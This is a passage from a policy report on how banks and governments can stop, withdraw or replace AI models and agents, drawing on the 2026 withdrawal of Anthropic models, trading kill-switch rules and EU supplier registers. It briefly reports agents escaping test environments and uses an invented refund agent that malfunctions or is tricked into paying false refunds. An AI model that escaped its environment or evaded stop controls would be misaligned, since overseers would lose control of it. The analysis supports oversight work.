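By June the Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic over who controls a model after a customer buys access to it. The department wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, under a procurement law meant to protect the government from dangers such as spying and sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

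On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. But a federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation under another law, had found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. It pointed out that officials had kept seeking a contract with a company they called a potential saboteur.

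The appeals ruling deferred considerably to the military, and it does not show that Anthropic would have tampered with anything. But its reasoning is hard to confine to the Pentagon, because almost every company that rents a model runs some version of the same risk of tampering. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued a government unhappy with the product could simply not buy it. That works well only for a customer that has not yet built anything on the model.

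The June order relied on the control that the Pentagon objected to. Commerce could not turn off Fable 5 directly, so it threatened criminal and civil penalties and left the shutdown to Anthropic. Anthropic could not have turned the model off if it had already handed the weights to its customers.

Foreign governments drew a similar lesson from the events of June. President Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), and the United States refused a British request for an exemption.

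### European powers and commercial cut-offs

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can now also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, so deployers might get more warning than they had in June, although Article 93 sets no notice period for them. A restriction limited to the EU should be easier to apply selectively than one based on nationality, because suppliers usually know where a business customer is registered.

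Companies also cut off customers for their own reasons, with widely varying notice. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding software firm Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the firm had less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still buy some capacity through other companies that hosted Claude, an option that customers did not have in June 2026.

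Other exclusions depend on where a customer is or who owns it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China or another unsupported country. A takeover could therefore make a software firm ineligible and stop its customers' agents, even though nothing about those customers had changed. Governments can also prompt such exclusions. A few weeks before the June order, Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company's access to its Mythos model after a US request, a source told Herrera and Nolan. US officials suspected that the company had ties to China.

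Scheduled retirement is the most orderly kind of withdrawal. On 31 March 2026, GitHub announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 from its coding assistant on 6 May, 36 days later. On 31 July, GitHub gave 32 days' notice for six more models and named a replacement for each. Administrators of large accounts may still need to enable the replacement before it can be used. A bank that takes three months to approve a new model could not finish within either notice period.

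### Two failures that call for different remedies

The runaway refund agent in the previous section illustrated a failure of stop control, because the invented bank needed to stop the agent and might have had to wait for its supplier. In June 2026, by contrast, deployers had working agents and could not prevent someone else from stopping them. The harm came from a lack of switch-over control, since a deployer with a tested substitute could have tolerated the loss.

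Remedies for one failure can make the other worse. A right to 90 days' notice before any withdrawal would help protect the invented bank from an inconvenient retirement. But if the developer discovered that strangers could trick the model into approving false refunds, the bank would want the model withdrawn that day, and the notice period would give the developer a reason to wait. An automatic backup model has a similar drawback, as in the earlier example of a gateway replacing a revoked model. The bank can reduce the conflict by controlling the block on payments itself, so that a backup model can start work but can't pay anyone until staff allow it.

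The two failures can also occur together. Withdrawing the model does not freeze the bank's payment queue, so the bank needs its own shutdown procedure even when someone else withdraws the model.

### When too many customers depend on a model

A developer or a government might also hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model because so many people rely on it. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams examined how developers could respond to dangers found after release. The options they considered ranged from restricting particular users, features or uses to shutting a model down. They advised developers to keep control over access, prepare response plans and teams, and establish with customers beforehand that they could take such measures. They also recognised that developers would have commercial reasons to avoid taking them.

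Their advice about access looks sound after June 2026. Anthropic had kept control of access, and it removed two models from its own services and from other companies' clouds in one evening. The graduated options were not available on the first night, which left only a shutdown. Anthropic could not restrict particular users because it could not tell who was a foreign national. Restricting a capability eventually worked, through the new classifier, but Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train it and get the government's agreement.

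O'Brien and colleagues wrote the paper mainly for developers deciding to act on their own initiative, but in June the government imposed the decision and the developer, Anthropic, disagreed with it. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which sounds like the reluctance O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. But Anthropic also believed the danger was minor, and a company that believed this would have resisted even with far fewer customers, so we can't tell from this case how much each reason mattered.

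The government showed little reluctance at first, issuing the order about a day after Jassy's call. This is weak evidence that dependence doesn't matter, because hardly anyone had had time to depend on Fable 5 and nearly all its users could move to another model. The return of Mythos 5 fits better with the theory that dependence matters. US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got it back first, while Britain's request for an exemption failed. Officials may give much more weight to dependence at home than abroad, which would put banks outside the United States at a disadvantage.

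In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, as Anthropic pointed out in court. The natural explanation is that the Pentagon depended on Claude, because removing a model from military systems takes time. But the Pentagon may also have thought the immediate danger was small, and the California court took its continued interest in Anthropic as a sign that its fear of sabotage was not genuine. Commercial promises can also delay a withdrawal. GitHub decided to keep one of the models it was retiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual customers on annual plans.

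How quickly firms can switch models affects whether a regulator would withdraw one, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 firms run agents on a model and each loses £50,000 for every day without it. Withdrawing the model costs them £500 million in total if they need 20 days to move to another, and £25 million if they need one day. A regulator who saw a 10% chance that the model would cause £1 billion of harm would expect £100 million of harm from leaving it on. Comparing only these sums, the regulator would leave the model running if firms needed 20 days to switch and withdraw it if they needed one, although the danger is the same.

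So switch-over control protects more than the firm that has it. Each deployer that can switch models quickly reduces the pressure to leave a dangerous model running, which makes it easier for others to stop it. June 2026 was an easy test in this respect, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Opus 4.8 stayed on throughout. Opus 4.8 took over work from Fable 5 and later became the model to which Anthropic sends Fable 5's blocked requests. Withdrawing a model that serves as a fallback in this way would be a much harder decision.

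## Rules that place the stop with a named firm or person

In June 2026 Anthropic controlled the stop, the US government decided when to use it, and deployers had to answer to their customers for the result. Financial regulators have sometimes written rules that give the same party both control of the stop and responsibility for the result. The strictest of these rules apply to electronic trading, where software has placed orders without human approval for decades and has occasionally run out of control.

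### Brokers and "direct and exclusive control"

Most investors trade on a stock exchange through a broker that is a member. By the late 2000s, some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code, with no checks along the way. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was responsible for every order sent under its code, but might not know of an order or be able to block it. The invented bank would be in much the same position if its software firm's agent could pay refunds without going through any of the bank's own controls.

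The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, banned the practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), requires brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange. Financial controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Regulatory controls must block orders that would break trading rules. The broker must keep both sets of controls under its "direct and exclusive control".

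The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains what "direct and exclusive control" means in practice. The broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and nobody else may adjust them, except that an outside vendor may change a setting when the broker tells it to in a particular case. A vendor may also design, build and maintain the tools and keep them on its own premises. The vendor must be independent of the customer whose orders the tools check, and the broker must examine the tools itself rather than rely on the vendor's assurances.

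The one exception is that a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. This requires a written contract and a thorough review beforehand, and the first broker remains responsible. SEC staff, interpreting the rule in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), state that a broker may never hand over the financial controls. They also reject "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and then tries to cancel it.

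Some firms objected that their customers' own technology was just as good, and one warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" for certain kinds of trading. The SEC replied that relying on customers' technology would in effect let them police themselves. Others feared that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC answered that the duty falls only on the broker with access to the exchange. Assigning the duty to one firm would also be useful for AI agents, since each firm in a long chain may otherwise assume that another is responsible for stopping the agent.

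### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its systems failed. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

On 1 August 2012 Knight's order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, mishandled 212 small orders. It kept sending pieces after it had filled the orders, and in about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million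 SEC fine* (2013).

This happened because a technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting attached to the new orders switched it on. The old code had originally included a counter to stop it when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code.

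Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy.

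Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

Knight owned the router, so it had the right, and presumably the ability, to stop it. But Knight did not know what was wrong, and nobody had instructions to disconnect the router without knowing. An automatic limit would have worked far sooner than any person could. If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit connected to the router would have tripped within the first second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

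Rule 15c3-5 had put the stop with the right firm, Knight, but Knight had not built it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and Knight's internal reviews had never considered whether the router might malfunction.

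Some brokers still fall short. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that let an exchange set their financial limits and firms that don't understand how their vendors' controls work.

### The European kill function

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, which lets it cancel some orders without cancelling all of them.

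In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explained that a firm may combine switches and procedures rather than use a single button, provided that one decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all or any part of its orders.

Cancelling orders would not have saved Knight, because the damage came from trades already executed and the router would have kept sending more orders. Other articles of the regulation address Knight's problem more closely. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. Compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever holds the kill function, and firms must test how they would make contact outside trading hours. Firms must also have a plan for the orders and positions left after a shutdown,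 and review and test their arrangements every year.

All this also applies to software a firm buys. The firm remains fully responsible for it and must know enough about it to meet that responsibility. A firm that lets clients trade through its own exchange connection must be able to stop their orders, and only the firm may set their limits. If those clients give their own clients access, the firm must be able to tell the streams of orders apart, though it need not know who is behind each one. Requests between AI agents are often not labelled even this well, as in the earlier example of the cancelled delivery.

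The American and European trading rules therefore hold a firm accountable for orders and also give it the ability to stop them. They can do this because every order passes through a gate that the firm controls, in a standard format with a price and a quantity. The invented bank has a similar gate in its payment system, which is why the earlier table lists blocking payments among the few stops the bank holds outright. It has no such gate for what its agent writes to customers, and a promise in a message is much harder for a computer to check than whether a £6,000 refund exceeds a limit.

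### Responsibility for outsourced technology in banking

The general banking rules cover many more activities than the trading rules but are less specific about stopping them. Under DORA, a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. Its management body, normally the board, bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk and cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier by contract.

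Most of the control DORA gives a firm is indirect, through contract terms and exit plans. More directly, it requires firms to design their network connections so that they can cut or isolate them instantly, to keep a problem from spreading. If the invented bank were in the EU, this requirement would support having a switch between the agent and the payment system. But the lawmakers probably had cyberattacks in mind, and a bank could comply without being able to stop the software firm's program or freeze a queue of approved refunds.

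Britain's Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, also places responsibility with a named person. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. At a large bank, one of them is usually responsible for operations and technology. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must first show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

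The word "continuing" could matter a great deal for agents. Suppose the invented bank were British and its agent began approving every claim because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen. The responsible manager might have a good defence for the first ten minutes, but a poor one for the next hour if complaints were arriving and no one had ordered a stop. The Prudential Regulation Authority has already applied the regime in a case involving outsourced technology, fining the former technology chief of TSB, a British bank.

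Naming a manager in advance should speed up the decision to stop an AI agent, because staff know whose decision it is. The manager can order a stop inside the bank and usually has a budget to build the controls needed to carry it out. The manager's power over another company's systems comes only from the bank's contracts.

American regulators rely more on guidance. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties. Its central principle is that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. It covers the whole relationship, from planning to termination, and suggests contract terms a bank might seek. But it does not have the force of law, names no responsible individual and requires no switch, so of the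 banking measures here it comes closest to only assigning blame.

### What American supervisors expect of AI agents

On 17 April 2026, the same three agencies replaced their guidance on models, a term that in banking has mostly meant statistical tools such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, as the press reported, because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a footnote.

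The footnote's next sentence, which received less attention, tells banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to decide what controls any excluded tool needs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are still subject to the general expectations for a bank's activities. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. Both descriptions seem right.

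Including agents in SR 26-2 would probably have changed less than the criticism suggests. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The advice on vendor models mainly concerns whether they work. A bank should understand a vendor's model, validate it and monitor its results, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Such monitoring might reveal that a refund agent was approving too many claims, but somebody would still need a way to stop it.

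American supervisors have addressed AI more directly in material for their own examiners. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies behind SR 26-2, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in activities such as payments and customer service. The framework covers human control, accountability, vendors and operational resilience. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. An examiner who asks who can switch off an agent may well prompt a bank to find out, but a framework for examiners does not normally bind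 banks in the way that Rule 15c3-5 binds brokers.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators have increased their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with those efforts.

In a letter dated 23 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress for federal regulation and safety protocols for the most advanced AI systems. They cited incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments and warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the request as a call for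 an immediate and comprehensive framework for AI development.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the letter with the federal banking agencies' decision to keep agentic AI outside their guidance, but the two concern different firms. A law about the most advanced systems would probably put its main duties on model developers. It might make a developer's stop more dependable, but the invented bank would still need its own.

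### Interrupting and suspending under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing and stopping a high-risk AI system between its supplier and its deployer. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it in use and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The deployer must also suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. On paper, this division matches responsibility to control better than the general banking rules do.

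The Act would give the invented bank little help. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy but does not mention refund disputes, so the refund agent probably falls outside the list.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the EU postponed them, to the relief of banks. The new dates are December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot kept its original date of August 2026, but for now the Act does not entitle the invented bank to a way of stopping the chatbot.

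### Whether responsibility without control is fair

| Rule | Who answers | Ability to stop that the rule requires | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Broker with exchange access | Reject orders before they reach the exchange, under the broker's sole control | Securities trading |
| Regulation 2017/589 (EU) | Trading firm | Cancel all open orders; automatic switch-off after repeated executions | Algorithmic trading |
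| DORA (EU) | Financial firm and its board | Cut or isolate network connections | Most financial firms |
| Senior Managers regime (UK) | Named manager | None specified; the manager must take reasonable steps | Banks and other financial firms |
| Third-party guidance of 2023 (US) | Bank | None | Guidance only |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Bank | None | Guidance only; excludes agents |
| AI Act (EU) | Supplier and deployer | Supplier builds in a stop; deployer suspends use | High-risk uses, from December 2027 |

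A manager covered by one of the weaker rules could fairly complain that punishing the bank seems unjust if only another company can stop the agent, and pointless if punishment can't change what happens. Reed and colleagues have a similar doubt about the banking approach.

The usual reply is that the bank chose to buy an agent it could not stop. Holding the bank responsible gives it a reason to bargain for a stop or decline the product. Suppose the fault in the earlier invented example occurs once every two years. It costs £58,800 if the bank can block payments itself and £202,800 if the bank has to wait for its supplier. The bank's own block saves £144,000 per fault, or £72,000 a year on average. A bank that bears these losses should be willing to pay up to £72,000 a year more for an arrangement that includes the block. If it could leave the losses with its customers, it would have no financial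 reason to pay extra for the block.

The history of trading supports only part of this reply. Brokers did find ways to hold the controls after 2010, often by using tools from exchanges and vendors, and the work was affordable. When the SEC proposed the rule, it estimated that developing the technology would initially take an average of 150 hours in-house or cost about $35,000 if outsourced. But brokers were already answerable for orders under their codes before the rule, and some still sold naked access, so the SEC had to specify the control as well as the responsible firm. Similarly, Knight stood to bear its own trading losses, which turned out to be nearly 40 times the fine, yet it had not connected a limit to its router.

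Britain's test of reasonable steps removes some of the unfairness. A manager is not liable for failing to do the impossible, but might be liable for approving an agent that nobody at the bank could stop. This is fair if the manager had a real choice. A large bank can negotiate with its software firm or go elsewhere, but a small bank may find that every seller offers much the same terms. The small bank can still decline to use an agent, which seems tolerable for refund disputes because people can settle them by hand. Declining would be harder to accept if competitors' agents made the small bank's service look slow and expensive.

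Bargaining works better for stop control than for switch-over control. The invented bank can put a limit on its own payment system without asking a model developer, and it can insist that the software firm provide a switch. To protect its service against a withdrawal like Fable 5's, the bank needs somewhere else to send the work, and it can't tell whether it has an alternative until it knows which companies each product depends on.

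## Mapping suppliers and measuring whether they can be replaced

DORA requires banks and most other financial firms in the EU to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Each bank uses its register to manage its own risks, and supervisors use the combined registers partly to choose the critical providers they will oversee directly. The register helps mainly with switch-over control, because it records who supplies each service and how hard the supplier would be to replace. It has no field for who can stop the service or how fast they can do it.

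### What a bank records

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the format, which has 15 linked tables. A bank first gives each contract a reference number and enters how much it spent under it in the past year. It then adds a row for each service the contract covers and each business function the service supports. Each row records the contract's dates and classifies the service as one of 19 standard types.

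For services that support a critical or important function, the bank also records how many days' notice each side must give to end the contract in normal conditions, which country's law governs the contract, where the supplier provides the service from, and how heavily the function relies on the service. The highest reliance rating means that an interruption would damage the function immediately, severely and for a long time.

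Another table lists the functions. The bank decides whether each one is critical or important and enters the number of hours allowed for restoring it after a disruption. The invented bank could defend classing refund disputes either way. Card payments would continue without the agent, but a backlog of disputes would keep money from customers and could make the bank miss deadlines for answering complaints. If the bank classed refund disputes as not important, it would have to list the software firm but not the model developer. Suppose instead that the bank is in the EU and classes them as important.

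None of the 19 types of service is an AI model, so the bank would probably record its agent as "software as a service". Every supplier in a chain is recorded under the same type, so the model developer would have that label too. To find every bank that depends on a particular developer, a supervisor would have to search by company. This should work, because each company needs a standard identification code, but the code doesn't identify the model. In June 2026 a supervisor might have seen from the registers which banks depended on Anthropic, but not which of them used Fable 5.

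### How the register ranks the chain

Each supplier gets a rank that shows its distance from the bank. A company that contracts with the bank is at rank 1, its subcontractor is at rank 2, and so on down the chain. The bank also records which company receives each subcontractor's service, so a supervisor can rebuild the chain from the rows. Two suppliers can share a rank, as the developers of a main model and a backup model might.

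The bank lists only subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a service for a critical or important function, meaning their disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. The model developer clearly qualifies, since the agent can't settle a dispute without a model, but the company that sold the developer its chips probably doesn't.

The register covers the terms of the bank's own contracts but not those between its suppliers. The invented bank might record that its software firm must give 180 days' notice. But the developer could retire the model with about a month's notice, as in the retirements GitHub announced. Anyone relying on the register would then think the bank had six months to find a replacement when it had about one.

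### How a bank scores a supplier

For services that support critical or important functions, the bank rates how easily it could replace the supplier, on a four-point scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable". If it chooses either of the two ratings for the hardest-to-replace suppliers, it must give one or both of two reasons. The first is that there is no real alternative, for example because few companies offer the service or because it depends on proprietary technology. The second is that moving the data and the work to another supplier would cost too much, take too long or create new risks.

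It then enters the date of its last audit of the supplier, whether it has an exit plan, how hard it would be to bring the work back in-house, how serious losing the service would be, and whether it has identified an alternative supplier. The invented bank's entries might look like this:

| Field | Software firm | Cloud provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Company receiving the service | Bank | Software firm | Cloud provider |
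| Type of service | Software as a service | Software as a service | Software as a service |
| Notice to end the contract | 90 days by the bank, 180 by the firm | No field | No field |
| Reliance | Material | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Substitutability | Medium complexity | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Last audit | None | Probably not required | Probably not required |
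| Exit plan | Yes | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Bringing the work in-house | Difficult | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Impact of losing the service | Medium | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Alternative identified | Yes, a second software firm | Probably not required | Probably not required |

The instructions are somewhat ambiguous about which subcontractors the assessment covers. They say it covers "ICT third-party service providers" but explicitly include only one kind of subcontractor, the first outside company behind a supplier in the bank's own group. A cautious bank would assess the model developer anyway, because the entries for the software firm could all be accurate and still be misleading. If the second software firm used the same developer's model, it would be a good alternative if the first firm went bankrupt, but it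 could not replace the first if the developer withdrew the model.

The scores are also rough. Each bank defines the levels itself, so one bank's "medium complexity" may be another's "highly complex". The register has no field for how many days a replacement would take or what it would cost, which are most of what a bank would want to know. If the invented bank allowed 24 hours to restore its handling of refund disputes and needed four months to replace the software firm, the register would show the 24 hours but not the four months. A bank can also answer "yes" to having an exit plan that nobody has tested, and it doesn't have to name the alternative supplier.

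### Checks before signing and after a change

A bank also has to look for concentration before it signs a contract. Under Article 29 of DORA, a bank buying a service for a critical or important function must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the bank would end up with several such contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. It must weigh the costs and benefits of other solutions, such as using different suppliers. If the supplier may subcontract the work, the bank must also assess whether a long or complex chain would make the work harder to monitor. Article 29 sets no limit on concentration, and a bank may decide that the concentration is worth accepting.

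Suppose the invented bank wants a fraud-checking agent from a second, unconnected software firm. Someone who compared only the names on the two contracts would find no concentration, even if both agents ran on the same developer's model. The wording of Article 29 doesn't clearly cover this case, because the bank has no contract with the developer. But under the preamble to the register rules, firms should assess concentration risk as part of monitoring their subcontracting chains, and a bank that took this seriously would trace both agents to the developer.

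Delegated Regulation 2025/532, which came into force in July 2025, sets more detailed rules on subcontracting. Before a bank lets a supplier subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function, it has to assess, among other things, whether the supplier can choose and monitor its subcontractors properly. The contract must specify which parts of the service the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The supplier must give the bank advance notice of material changes to these arrangements and wait until the bank has approved them or the time for objecting has passed. If the supplier goes ahead despite an objection, the bank can terminate the contract.

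These rules work well for a planned change of developer, but less well for a change between one developer's models. If the software firm wanted to move the refund agent from OpenAI's model to Google's, the invented bank would have time to test the new model and object. But when Notion moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, both were Anthropic models. If the bank's software firm made a similar switch, it might not count as a change in subcontracting.

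After a sudden withdrawal, a notice period meant to protect the bank could keep its agent out of service even though a replacement is ready. The bank can avoid this by approving a named backup developer, and preferably a named model, in the original contract.

### Where the map ends

The EU's financial supervisory authorities drafted subcontracting rules with an article that would have had banks monitor the whole subcontracting chain. The Commission rejected that article in January 2025 because it went beyond what DORA had authorised the authorities to write, and the final rules omit it. A bank still has to name the important subcontractors in its register, but it relies heavily on its direct supplier to identify them.

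*New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) reports that many banks cannot say what software even their direct IT provider runs. It cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit that provider. A bank without audit rights can ask which model its agent uses but cannot easily check the answer.

British firms report a similar gap for AI. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) also reports that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Firms tend to overrate their own knowledge, so 24% may be too high.

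A register also describes the chain only as of its last update, so it would miss an outside service that an agent has since chosen on its own.

### New York's search for single points of failure

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers licensed in the state, starts from a firm's functions rather than its contracts. In a letter of 10 September 2026 on cyber risk assessments, it told firms to check whether several critical functions depend on the same cloud provider, software platform or other shared service. Firms that adopt AI should also assess how AI changes their reliance on vendors, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York tells financial firms to update cyber risk assessments at least annually* (2026).

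Pape (2026) notes in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the department's earlier vendor guidance did not address functions that share a provider. It dealt more with each vendor separately. For instance, according to McDermott's *NYDFS clarifies expectations for third-party cyber risk management*, it covered contract terms requiring a vendor to disclose its subcontractors and letting the firm reject some of them.

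The September letter explains how the department interprets its existing cybersecurity regulation and creates no new obligations. It also points out failings the department has found at firms, including not accounting for interconnected risks. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) describes the letter as the standard that examiners will use, so firms have good reason to follow it.

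Firms must update their assessments at least once a year and after any material change to their cyber risk. WilmerHale's examples of these changes include significant outsourcing and major developments such as frontier AI models. A bank that reassessed its risks after every important model release would do so several times a year.

To follow the letter, the invented bank could list refund disputes, fraud checks and its other critical functions, write down every company each one depends on, and look for names that recur. A complete DORA register would contain much of the same information, but someone would still have to sort it by developer rather than by contract. The New York approach also has a weakness, because the department did not set a common format. Supervisors can combine DORA registers to see which companies many banks rely on, but they can't easily do this with assessments that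 each firm writes in its own way.

### Counting developers instead of suppliers

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, shows how much a bank can miss by counting only its direct suppliers. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if a single company has the whole market and close to 0 if many companies each have a small share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated.

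Suppose the invented bank buys agents from five software firms, each of which does a fifth of the work. The index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, which corresponds to five equal suppliers. But four of the firms use the same developer's model, and the fifth uses another developer's. Measured by developer, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which corresponds to about one and a half equal developers.

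If each software firm uses only one developer, a bank that looks only at its direct suppliers may underestimate concentration but can't overestimate it. Combining the shares of two firms that use the same developer, a and b, raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The index by developer can be lower than the index by direct supplier only if some software firms divide their work among several developers.

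The result also depends on what the shares measure. If the firm that used the second developer handled 60% of the work and the other four handled 10% each, the index would be 0.40 by software firm and 0.52 by developer. Counting contracts would still give 0.20 and 0.68. For an agent that pays refunds, the number or value of its decisions seems a better measure than the number of contracts.

A high index doesn't always mean that a bank is in danger, because the index doesn't measure how easily the bank can switch developers. A bank that used one developer but had tested a substitute could be safer than a bank that split its work between two developers and couldn't move either half.

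### How much financial firms rely on the same developers

The largest of the surveys on this, presented in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, which answered between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the financial industry relied on OpenAI. The Cambridge report found that 57% of industry respondents used Google's models and 35% used Anthropic's.

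These figures measure how many organisations use a developer at all, so they can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl index. The industry percentages for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic add up to 168%, so many firms must use more than one of them. A firm that uses OpenAI to summarise meetings counts the same as one whose payments would stop without it. The industry group consists of 203 fintechs (financial technology companies) and 149 traditional institutions, so 76% isn't a figure for banks.

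This reliance could soon matter for agents, because 52% of industry respondents in the survey had adopted agentic AI, though more than half of those were still running pilots. Among regulators, 43% were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of industry respondents. Only 24% of regulators collected data on how the industry was using AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, so most of the regulators worried about concentration probably can't measure it.

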